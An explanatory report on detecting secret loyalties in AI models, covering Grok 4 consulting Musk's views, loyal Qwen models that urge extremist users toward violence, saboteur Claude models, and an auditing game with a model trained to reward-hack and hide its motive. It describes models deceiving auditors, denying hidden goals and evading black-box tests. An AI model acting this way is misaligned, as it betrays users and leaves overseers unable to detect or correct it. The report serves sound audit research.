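# Auditor Access and Developer Control in the Search for Hidden AI Loyalties

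## What is a secret loyalty, and what could an auditor examine to find one?

A secret loyalty is an AI model's disposition to advance one actor's interests, put there deliberately and not disclosed. Researchers call that actor the model's principal, which may be a state, a company, a party or a single person. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots, coding agents and office assistants. A few companies build the most capable ones, and users rarely see any of the process. An AI audit is an examination of such a model, or of its developer, by somebody outside the company.

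Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without the knowledge of users, auditors or operators (the businesses and agencies that build the model into their own services). *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) adds the developer to the list of those deceived. That addition fits a loyalty that one engineer slipped in, because nearly everyone an auditor will meet at the company would be unaware of it. It doesn't fit a loyalty that the chief executive ordered, since the top of the company would already know.

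Kwon and colleagues distinguish these cases from overt loyalties. A developer may write in its model specification, the document that describes how the model should behave, that the model defers to the company on some matter. People can read that and object to it, and customers and regulators can respond, but nobody can respond to a secret loyalty until somebody finds it.

The same authors sort secret loyalties along two dimensions, which *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* explains. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects the model's behavior. The narrowest loyalties have a single activation condition, which security researchers call a trigger, such as a fixed phrase. With the broadest, the model treats every task as a possible chance to help its principal. Action breadth is the degree to which the model chooses actions to suit the context,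 instead of carrying out actions the attacker specified beforehand.

Suppose a government buys an AI assistant that drafts briefings, summarizes public consultations and sorts correspondence for every department, and the assistant secretly favors one minister. In the narrowest version, a particular phrase in a document makes it drop the minister's name from a list of people responsible for an overspend, and it never does anything else. If the activation is broader, the assistant makes the same omission in every document about overspending. If the action is broader too, it might, on different days, soften the summary of a critical inspection, list the costs first when presenting a rival's proposal, and file an awkward letter as low priority. None of these would look odd by itself, since civil servants routinely make such choices.

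The broad version differs in kind from a standard backdoor. In a standard backdoor, as Kwon (2026) explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the response. With a broad loyalty, the attacker fixes only a goal and the model works out when and how to serve it, so a method that reconstructs triggers may have nothing to reconstruct. Kwon does see one advantage for the defender, which is that the list of states, large companies, powerful individuals and AI labs that might plausibly want a loyal model is long but finite, while possible triggers are practically endless. An auditor can therefore ask whether the assistant is loyal to a particular minister, though it takes many varied tests to tell favoritism from noise. Researchers have already begun to practice on models that they made loyal on purpose, as Lamerton and Roger (2026)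 did for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*.

### Grok 4 in July 2025

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released on July 9, 2025, is an example of a publicly used model with an undisclosed orientation toward one person. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in the blog post *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking for a one-word answer on which side Grok supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. The reasoning log displayed to the user showed that Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched his posts on the social network X, and then answered "Israel". In another such test, by the data scientist Jeremy Howard, 54 of the 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

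The behavior had something like an activation condition. The Decoder reported that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked about abortion and the First Amendment, but not when asked for the best type of mango. Small changes in wording also mattered. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, the model ran different searches and returned a long comparison table. The behavior also varied when the wording stayed the same. When another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

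Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message, did not mention Musk and included an instruction to use sources representing all sides. Willison guessed that the model had put together two facts, that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. On July 15 xAI gave much the same explanation, writing that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI presented this as a fault and added a line to the system prompt requiring answers based on independent analysis.

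If that account is right, nobody put the orientation there, and Grok 4 did not have a secret loyalty in the strict sense. The account is plausible because it fits both the prompt and the odd effect of the word "one", but outsiders could not check it. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) notes that the model had no system card, the safety report that developers usually publish. eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* records that when journalists from the news agency AFP asked Grok whether its programming told it to consult Musk, Grok denied it. The denial may have been literally true, but it did not explain why the searches happened. Users had only questions, answers and a visible log, which were enough to establish what the model did only because the log showed the searches. They would have needed xAI's training data and internal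 records to establish whether anyone had trained the model to do it.

### From pretraining to release

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which it uses to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer's software adjusts the weights over trillions of words and word fragments, much of this text from the public internet. This is the easiest stage for an outsider to reach, since anybody can publish text that may end up in the collection. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a security researcher, Pliny the Liberator, whose text in public code repositories gave users a way around the safety guardrails of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The paper also notes that an outsider cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters, enters the training run or has the intended effect.

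Post-training comes next. The developer trains the model further on much smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as example answers and human ratings of its replies, until the text predictor behaves like an assistant. Most of this material is private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect that tampering at this stage would mostly require an insider. They also suspect that companies vet this material less strictly than internet text, because companies expect attacks from outside.

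Throughout training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. An auditor can use them to narrow down when a loyalty entered, since one that is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next must have entered in between. Checkpoints are also a way to insert a loyalty, because someone with the right permissions could replace the legitimate weights with another set. Companies increasingly use existing models to help build new ones, so a model that is already loyal might pass the loyalty to its successor. Kwon regards this last route as a place to concentrate monitoring, since such a model would have to touch the training data, the weights or the instructions of the next one.

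At release, the developer chooses a checkpoint and adds a system prompt, input and output filters, and sometimes software that routes each request to one of several models. A loyalty could exist entirely in these added parts. For example, if the government department that runs the minister's assistant writes its own system prompt, one sentence in it could make the assistant favor the minister, and an auditor who examined only the weights would not find it.

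### Five kinds of access

What an auditor can find therefore depends on what they are allowed to examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) borrows the terms black-box, gray-box and white-box from software testing and adds "outside-the-box" for everything around the model. For secret loyalties, it helps to split outside-the-box access into training data and company records, because they provide different kinds of evidence.

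| Kind of access | What the auditor can do | A use on the minister's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more | Submit the same scandal under different ministers' names and compare the briefings |
| Gray-box | The same, with some internal information or control, such as output probabilities or limited fine-tuning (further training on the auditor's examples) | See how likely the assistant was to write a criticism that it left out |
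| White-box | Inspect and modify the weights and the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes for each input | Look for internal signs that the model treats this minister differently from the others |
| Training-data | Read or search the material that the developer trained the model on | Search for the minister's name and for documents with no clear origin |
| Process | Examine code, change histories, logs, compute records, documents and staff | Ask who added a data set, who approved it, and whether every training run had a stated purpose |

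Papers define these access levels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning by the auditor as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies most of it as gray-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists it as outside-the-box. Papers also disagree about training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it in white-box access, while Cen and Alur (2024) write in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that white-box auditors typically do not get it. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts training data under white-box in its glossary but under outside-the-box in its table of access levels. A statement that an auditor had "white-box access" therefore means little without a list of what the auditor had access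 to.

How much an auditor can learn about the training data also matters. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure. The lowest gives an evaluator information such as which topics were excluded and which subjects fine-tuning covered, and the middle level gives proportions. Only the highest lets the evaluator query the data. They had in mind evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where it helps to know what share of the data concerns biology. The first two levels would be close to useless for finding a secret loyalty, because a few hundred documents about one minister would barely change any percentage.

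The five kinds of access do not form a single ranking from weak to strong. Brundage and colleagues say that the first three are cumulative, so that white-box access includes gray-box and gray-box includes black-box, and that outside-the-box access is separate. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights has white-box access to it but may know nothing about its training data. A developer could also let an auditor search the training data in a locked room without ever handing over the weights. According to Casper and colleagues' table of techniques, even full white-box access does not let an auditor evaluate the data or the developer's methods. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) therefore ask that audits for secret loyalties cover the model, its training data and the code that trained it.

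An auditor can also run short of queries and computing power, as well as access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three resources together: how deep into the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large an analysis tool the auditor could train. Estimating a small classifier's bias between two groups depended more on queries and computing power than on depth of access. Depth was decisive for catching a developer who reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. The second task is more like a search for a secret loyalty because it assumes that the developer cheats. But neither task is such a search, and the models in both were tiny, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over.

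### Who might have planted it

The developer's leadership could order a loyalty. For example, a chief executive might want influence over the government that buys the minister's assistant. A lone insider, meaning anyone with legitimate access to the developer's systems, could plant one out of conviction, over a grievance or for foreign money. An outside attacker, most plausibly an intelligence service, could break into the company or plant the loyalty through public text. A government with leverage over the company could also demand one, and in the invented case the demand might come from the minister's own office.

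Researchers disagree about who poses the greatest risk of creating secretly loyal AI. Davidson and colleagues name the leaders of AI projects, especially once AI systems have replaced the employees who might have noticed. Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely culprits, given their resources and record of sabotage, and rate insiders as moderately likely. They differ partly because they consider different periods, with Davidson and colleagues writing about systems that surpass top human experts.

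How far an auditor can trust the evidence depends on who planted the loyalty. If a foreign intelligence service did it, the developer is a victim and wants the auditor to succeed, and its logs probably haven't been falsified, even where they are incomplete. A lone insider is a harder case, because that person may maintain some of the logs. If the developer's leadership did it, the auditor receives the model, the data and the records from the suspect. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

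Financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud, according to Brundage and colleagues, who conclude that an audit regime must either exclude some deception from its scope or include unusually deep access and testing. An audit for secret loyalties cannot exclude deception, because deception is what it is looking for. It therefore needs the deeper access and testing, but these may not be enough, since a culprit who controls the evidence can control what auditors see at any level of access.

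## What can an auditor find by only questioning the model?

Questioning a model takes less cooperation from the developer than any other audit. Anyone with a customer account can do it, and an insider who has falsified the training logs still has to let the model answer. How much an auditor learns this way depends mostly on how often the loyalty shows. Banerjee and Aarne consider a systematic political slant, such as favor toward the Chinese Communist Party, relatively straightforward to detect in standard evaluations. If the minister's assistant praised its minister in every briefing, a few dozen questions would probably reveal it. An assistant that misbehaves in only one kind of situation is much harder to catch, because the auditor has to think of that situation first.

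### Five levels of auditor knowledge

Lamerton and Roger built models of this harder sort for *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They used three sizes of Qwen-2.5, Alibaba's openly downloadable model family, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights. All three were loyal to the same politician. The loyalty activated when there was evidence that the user held extreme views which, if acted on, would help that politician. The model then encouraged the user to act, even if that meant violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

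In test conversations that met the activation condition, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. It did so in at most 2.5% of conversations that concerned the right politician but lacked the condition, and in at most 1% of those where an extreme user favored somebody else. An auditor would therefore see a normal chatbot unless they happened to meet the condition, in which case they would probably see blatant loyalty.

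Lamerton and Roger then varied how much the auditor knew, using the same five techniques at each level of knowledge. In direct interrogation, the auditor asks the model whom it serves. In two other techniques, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply, either as an ordinary answer or as a private notepad, and the model continues. In the fourth, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In the fifth, the auditor writes one opening message and the model writes both sides of the conversation from there. A customer in an ordinary chat window can use only direct interrogation. The other four techniques still count as black-box because they reveal nothing about the model's internals, but they require a connection that lets the auditor control the format, which a developer can decline to offer.

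Each technique had ten handwritten prompts, each run three times, giving 30 answers per technique, model and level. The table shows the share of answers from the three main models that revealed the loyalty.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Range across single techniques | All five techniques together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
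| 3 | The same, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | The same as level 2, plus the principal | 0–17% | 3–6% |
| 5 | Both the principal and the activation condition | 0–33% | 5–17% |

None of the 1,350 answers at the first three levels counted as a hit. Surprisingly, knowing the politician's name helped the auditor, but knowing only the activation condition did not. The scoring may explain part of the difference. An answer counted only if it named the politician, described the right kind of user and showed that the model would encourage extreme acts. At level 4, the auditor's question already included the name.

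The 0 to 17% figures are rates per answer, so they understate what an auditor who asks repeatedly could find. At level 4, the 150 answers from each model included seven hits for the smallest, five for the middle one and nine for the largest. The original Qwen models, without the loyalty, gave none. An auditor who already suspected the right politician and used all five techniques would therefore have had some evidence in all three cases. This didn't hold for three further 7-billion-weight variants that Lamerton and Roger tested, which yielded one hit, one hit and none.

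A hit is hard to recognize because models under pressure to confess often invent hidden objectives. Lamerton and Roger used an AI judge that knew the true loyalty to mark the answers from all their models. It flagged 106 answers as hits, but they rejected 35 of these after checking them by hand. A real auditor would not know the true loyalty, and would have to test every confession before treating it as a finding.

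### Loyal-looking answers from models without the loyalty

Fixed prompts are a crude way to audit, so Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source tool from the AI developer Anthropic. In Petri, a second AI model invents scenarios, plays the user over several turns and adjusts to the replies, while a judge model scores the transcripts. The researchers ran 20 audits for each model at each level. At the first four levels, loyal models scored largely the same as the originals.

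The loyal behavior first appeared at level 5, where Petri had full information and played angry supporters of the politician. Lamerton and Roger read the transcripts themselves and found it in 40% of audits of the smallest and largest models and 50% of audits of the middle one. But the original 1.5-billion-weight model, which had no loyalty, produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits.

The behavior is going along with a user who wants to do something terrible for a politician, and a small model with weak safeguards will often go along with terrible requests no matter who benefits. An auditor who saw only that transcript could easily report a loyalty that isn't there.

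The auditor has to run the same test with other names to tell loyalty from general compliance. Lamerton and Roger did this with four other politicians on the 7-billion-weight model. With the fixed techniques and full knowledge, the true principal produced hits in 9 of 50 answers (18%) and the others in 2 to 4 (4% to 8%), but the confidence intervals overlap. Petri's scores also set the true principal apart on three of four measures. When they repeated the swap with Petri at level 4, where the auditor knows the principal but not the condition, they found no meaningful difference.

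Some audits probably missed the loyalty mainly because the models didn't act on it reliably. The models acted on it in about 70% of the test conversations, but in only 40% to 50% of the audits in which Petri had been told the exact condition. The three further variants acted on it in more than half of the test conversations, but at level 5 two of them never did so under Petri and the other did in three of 20 audits. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could make the behavior more reliable. That would help an auditor who finds the right situation, since the model would then misbehave almost every time. But a more capable model might also be better at keeping the secret or recognizing a test. With models this small and only 20 or 30 audits per cell, the results don't show which effect would be larger, and the zeros are not a detection rate for the leading models of late 2026.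 Lamerton and Roger conclude that black-box techniques probably need to be combined with white-box audits and monitoring of the training data. An AI monitor did pick out some of the telltale examples in their data.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor holds *n* conversations and none of them shows a loyalty. If each one independently had a probability *p* of showing it, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence, every value of *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest value that survives is

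*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 30 conversations this gives 9.5%. (The quick approximation 3/*n* gives 10%.) So finding nothing in 30 conversations is compatible with a loyalty that shows in almost one in ten. If the minister's assistant drafts 200 briefings a day, and the auditor's questions resemble the real ones, the assistant could slant about 19 briefings a day and still pass such an audit.

The 30 answers in each cell of Lamerton and Roger's experiment were not fully independent either, because they came from ten prompts asked three times each. In the worst case, each prompt always gets the same result, so the effective sample is ten and the highest rate the results can't rule out rises to 26%. Pooling all five techniques lowers that rate to about 2%, if they are treated as a single test.

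Turning the formula around gives the number of clean conversations an auditor needs in order to rule out a given rate:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Chance that one conversation shows the loyalty | Clean conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

*p* is the probability that a test conversation meets the activation condition, multiplied by the probability that the model then acts on the loyalty. In the Qwen models the second probability was around 70%. But if the auditor doesn't know what to ask, and only one in 10,000 conversations involves the sort of user who activates the loyalty, *p* falls to 0.007% and the auditor needs about 43,000 conversations.

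The figure also applies only to the kind of question the auditor asked. A government department's conversations might meet the activation condition every week, or only once, on the day before an election. The formula doesn't account for differences between the auditor's mix of conversations and the department's.

A more basic requirement is that a clean result be more likely from an honest model than from a loyal one. The fixed techniques did not meet this requirement at levels 1 to 3, where the loyal models and the originals all scored zero. An auditor who ran those tests on an unknown Qwen model and found nothing would have had no reason to become more or less suspicious. A somewhat better test doesn't help much. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is loyal, and uses a test that catches one loyal model in ten and never accuses an honest one. After a clean result,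 that estimate should fall to about 4.5%.

### The cost of searching

An auditor who doesn't know the principal or the activation condition could try every plausible combination. Lamerton and Roger propose listing the candidates for each, auditing every pair, and comparing how often the model acts. If there were 200 principals, 50 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the auditor would need 200 × 50 × 20 = 200,000 conversations.

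Lamerton and Roger call a brute-force search over even a moderately broad list computationally prohibitive. That seems too strong for a large AI company, which could run 200,000 automated conversations, but it may well be right for an outside auditor with a limited number of queries. Somebody would also have to investigate each false alarm. With 10,000 pairs, a test that wrongly flags just 1% of innocent pairs would produce about 100 of them.

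Twenty conversations per pair can also miss a loyalty that the model rarely acts on. If the model acts on its loyalty 40% of the time in the right situation, at least one of the 20 conversations will almost certainly show it. If it acts on it 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that none of them will.

Kwon counts the finite list of plausible principals in the defender's favor, and it keeps the 200 principals manageable. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that an auditor has to catch a loyalty only once per principal. Both points help most against a broad loyalty, where nearly any of the 50 conditions would expose the minister's assistant. Against a narrow loyalty, 49 of the 50 conditions may be useless and the right one may be missing from the list, so the 50 is a much less reliable estimate than the 200.

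An auditor who already suspects a particular principal needs far fewer conversations. Suppose a journalist discovers that the minister's brother-in-law is a large investor in the company that built the assistant. The auditor can then test one principal instead of 200, which takes 1,000 conversations. Testing four other ministers as controls would bring the total to 5,000, a fortieth of the full search.

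The controls are worth the money because without them, an auditor who finds the assistant being kind to the minister can't tell whether it is kind to all ministers. Each control should use the same document, the same overspend and a minister of similar rank, so that as far as possible only the name differs. The auditor could also compare the model with a version from before anybody could have tampered with it, but a black-box auditor seldom has one. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests comparing models from different companies, on the grounds that their loyalties would be uncorrelated. This could work as a first screen, although such models also differ for innocent reasons.

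Detecting subtle favoritism takes far more conversations than detecting blatant misconduct, because it shows up only as a difference in rates between ministers. Suppose the assistant softens 30% of its summaries of critical inspections for the favored minister and 20% for the others. By the standard sample-size formula, an auditor needs about 290 summaries per minister to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. With five ministers and 50 conditions, the total rises from 5,000 conversations to 72,500.

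### Could audits catch the loyalties that are possible today?

In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), which is labeled a rough research note, Davidson of the research organization Forethought wrote that "today black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty". He added that this could change as models become better at hiding secrets. Kwon and colleagues wrote in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that people can already give openly downloadable models loyalties that evade black-box auditing.

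These statements conflict less than they appear to. Davidson says that audits have a very hard time catching loyalties triggered by a password, so his optimism is most plausible for a model that pursues its hidden goal all the time. The Qwen models fall between these two cases. Their trigger was a type of user rather than a fixed phrase, but it was still narrow enough to hide nearly everything. Davidson gave his estimate in passing and ran no experiment to support it, so actual attempts to catch misbehaving models provide better evidence.

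*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging test. Five versions of Anthropic's model Claude, three of which sabotaged work for Anthropic, went through a lighter form of the company's pre-release audit. Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does this job in the company's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two models.

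This result depended on a human researcher. Petri's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the other two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores, which included clear sabotage and even statements of intent. This evidence didn't stand out in the averages because they covered thousands of conversations, in which the innocent models also behaved erratically. An auditor who receives only average scores from the developer could miss a loyalty that is plainly visible in the transcripts.

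This task was easier than finding a secret loyalty. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, and one wrote in its visible reasoning that it had a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic. The auditor also knew the kind of misconduct to look for and its intended victim, which puts him nearer the top of Lamerton and Roger's scale than the bottom.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors that had no such hint. It used 56 models built to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and not to confess to it readily. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the behavior, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another AI model write many varied openings for the target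 model to continue as raw text.

That is far better than zero, but the averages overstate how well an auditor would do at finding hidden loyalties. Some of the 14 behaviors, such as constant flattery, appear in ordinary replies, and ten guesses is a generous allowance. On the models most resistant to confessing, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Giving the investigator summaries of Petri audits slightly lowered its overall success rate, to 30.9%, as it tended to pursue whatever Petri had found and asked far fewer questions of its own.

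One case in the benchmark is close to a narrow loyalty. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everybody else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it a tool that makes the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated people from different companies. The investigator identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This makes searching easier, because the activation condition appeared in the model's output and nobody had to guess it from a list. The same idea produced no hits on Lamerton and Roger's models until the auditor knew the principal, so it is unreliable, but it takes little effort to try.

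More attempts followed in July 2026 at Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026), a weekend research sprint with a track on detection and auditing. One entrant questioned a loyal model with 7 billion weights that the organizers had supplied. The model denied having any hidden agenda. The entrant then gave it business and legal scenarios in which only the company's name changed. Its answers recommended strict regulatory scrutiny for one company but excused the other's dominance of its market. This is the right kind of comparison, although it covers only one model and was done in a weekend. An auditor should also run the same scenarios on a version of the model without the loyalty, because ordinary training text may also lead a model to favor one company.

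## What does access to a model's internals add?

Comparing a model's answers across different names can show that it favors somebody, but only if the auditor has asked about the right situation. In 2024 Casper and colleagues made the first full case that auditors therefore need more than questions and answers. They argued mainly that answers showing no fault can't prove the model has none, while somebody who understands the model's internal computation can, at least in principle, gather evidence that a fault is absent.

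They had practical complaints too. An auditor who sees only the final output can't distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. And a model's explanations of its decisions tend not to match how it reached them, so asking the minister's assistant why it left out a name is unlikely to reveal the real reason.

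Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what suits their views. An auditor who wants to know whether a model treats conservatives and liberals differently, but can only ask it questions, has to collect conversations and look for signs of different treatment. Access to the activations also lets the auditor train a classifier on them to guess whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If no classifier could do this, the model would have no basis for treating the two groups differently. That would be much better evidence of equal treatment than a large number of even-handed answers.

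This test is hard to apply to a secret loyalty. The minister's assistant has to keep track of which minister a document concerns to write the briefing, so the classifier would succeed on an honest assistant too. The auditor would have to show that the assistant doesn't hold one minister to a lower standard, which is a much vaguer property to look for in a list of numbers.

Cen and Alur put more weight on querying the model. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, they call black-box access the necessary minimum because it shows how the system behaves in practice, works on any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. They leave open when an auditor needs deeper access. Casper and colleagues would not object to the minimum, since their white-box auditor can also query the model, but they disagree with Cen and Alur about how much the additional access is worth.

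### Four uses on the minister's assistant

Casper and colleagues match each auditing technique to the information it requires. The easiest addition is output probabilities, which turn a black-box audit into a gray-box one. At every step, a language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software then draws a word using those probabilities. Users see only the word drawn. Say the assistant is summarizing a critical inspection and is about to write either "serious failings" or "some failings". It picks "serious" 20% of the time for the favored minister and 30% of the time for a rival. An auditor who sees only finished text needs about 290 summaries per minister to detect that gap reliably, while one who sees the probabilities can read off both figures with one query per minister.

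The same method works for a whole passage, including one that the assistant never wrote. The auditor supplies the passage and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of its words:

log P(passage | document) = Σ log P(word *t* | document, words before *t*).

If a sentence blaming the minister scores far lower than the same sentence about a rival, the auditor has something to follow up. The auditor still needs a range of documents, since a single gap in scores could come from an irrelevant feature of a name.

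With access to activations, the auditor can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's intermediate values as input. If *h* is the list of values for some input, the probe computes *w·h* + *b*, and the auditor adjusts *w* and *b* until the result is high for one kind of example and low for the other. For the minister's assistant, the auditor could train the probe on examples where the assistant is openly instructed to protect an invented official and examples where it has no such instruction. The auditor would then check whether the probe also gives high scores on documents about the real minister, when nobody has told the assistant to protect anyone. This might not work, because a model could represent an instruction quite differently from a trained disposition.

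A gradient shows how much a small change in each input value would raise or lower a chosen output. This lets the auditor search for an activation condition instead of guessing one. The auditor chooses a telltale output, such as a list of responsible officials that omits the minister, and software uses the gradient to repeatedly alter the document so that this output becomes more likely. If the altered documents keep mentioning an approaching election, the auditor can test whether an approaching election activates the loyalty.

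Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder with text than with images, because words don't change by small amounts, and that it often produces inputs no human can read. The auditor can get around the first problem by altering the activations directly. But a thorough search can probably push an honest model into odd outputs too, so the auditor should also run it for the other ministers.

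Casper and colleagues say fine-tuning is most useful for finding dormant abilities. After developers train a model to stop doing something, fine-tuning it on a few new examples can bring the behavior back. An auditor looking for a loyalty could train a copy of the assistant to be frank about its habits, using subjects unrelated to ministers, and then ask whom it favors. This training might also teach the copy to confess to loyalties it doesn't have. The auditor could check how often that happens by giving the same training to a model without the loyalty.

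### Anthropic's blind auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known blind test of such methods. One group of researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to discover it without knowing what it was.

The objective concerned reward models, which are AI models that score an assistant's replies during its training, in imitation of human raters. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47. It then exploited the other five as well, which is good evidence that it was pursuing high scores in general rather than following 47 separate habits. They also trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

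This had the structure of a broad secret loyalty, with a single concealed aim behind many acts that looked like harmless quirks. But it was not a secret loyalty, because adding chocolate to an omelette doesn't benefit any actor.

The teams first investigated freely. They then received one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviors with the same cause. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The first three teams succeeded, but the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

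Several of the teams' tactics needed no special access. They catalogued the model's quirks and asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of a private notepad for it to continue, and in the continuation it sometimes revealed that it was taking care not to mention reward models. These were good clues, but the successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the very small part of the training data that described the 52 mistakes. They could then read the list or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

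One researcher on the best team found this material in 90 minutes. That was quick, since Marks told VentureBeat that human teams spend a few days on audits of this kind. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. They gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that activated. One feature responded most strongly to training documents about the flaws of reward models.

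This astonished the researchers at Anthropic at first, because they seemed to have extracted hidden knowledge from the model. They then tried the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning and requires no access to the model's internals. It found the incriminating documents just as well.

The sparse autoencoder did better in another test. If an auditor notices chocolate in an omelette recipe and searches the training data for similar text, the search returns only more recipes. But when the researchers looked at the features active while the model wrote the recipe, they found some about reward models among those about cooking. Switching these features on and off changed whether the model added chocolate. In the case of the minister's assistant, an auditor who could make a softened summary harsh again by turning down one feature would know much more about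 the cause of the softening than one who had only counted softened summaries.

### Were the weights or the data decisive?

The game can't fully separate the effects of the two, because each team had either both or neither.

| | With a sample of the training data | Without training data |
|---|---|---|
| With the weights | Three teams, all successful | No team |
| Without the weights | No team | One team, unsuccessful |

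Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and one of four equally able teams was going to fail, the restricted team would still have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The restricted team may also have been less able than the others. One reader, who had applied to join it and been turned down, doubted that it did as well as professional jailbreakers (people who specialize in getting around a model's safeguards) could have.

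The teams' work suggests that the training data mattered more than the model's internals. Anthropic calls access to the data crucial, and semantic search worked without the weights. According to a reader's notes on the paper, also titled *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, only two teams could use sparse autoencoders. If that is right, one team succeeded without the main white-box tool. The researcher who used the tool also relied on the data, reading the training documents that activated the feature to work out what it meant. A team with the weights but no data would have had to interpret the feature some other way.

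The data was unusually helpful, though, because it contained documents that spelled out the secret. Marks noted in the comments on the announcement of *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* that this probably also made the model's knowledge easier to extract in other ways. When the researchers had the model write freely from an empty prompt, 2.4% of the texts revealed something about the 52 mistakes. At that rate, 100 texts would have a 91% chance of including at least one clue, and an auditor can generate them without the weights if the connection allows raw text. Marks regarded the 2.4% as an artifact of how they trained this particular model. Still, the result suggests that the fourth team failed partly because of what it tried or what its connection allowed.

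*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Meta's openly downloadable Llama 3.3 70B and found a much clearer contrast. After the model had been trained to keep its secret, every black-box method tested had a success rate close to zero, including having the model narrate from outside its role as the assistant, which had worked in 11.4% of attempts on Anthropic's original. But an off-the-shelf sparse autoencoder, which had not been trained on the incriminating documents, contained a feature that was active just where the model exploited one of the supposed mistakes. These included needless decimal places, film recommendations and encouragement to vote, which have nothing obvious in common.

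This result comes closest to filling the empty cell with weights and no data, but it doesn't quite fill it, because the researchers already knew the answer and found the feature by running the model on prompts from its own training set. In the original Llama model, the feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor without that background might well have taken it for a chemistry feature and moved on. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

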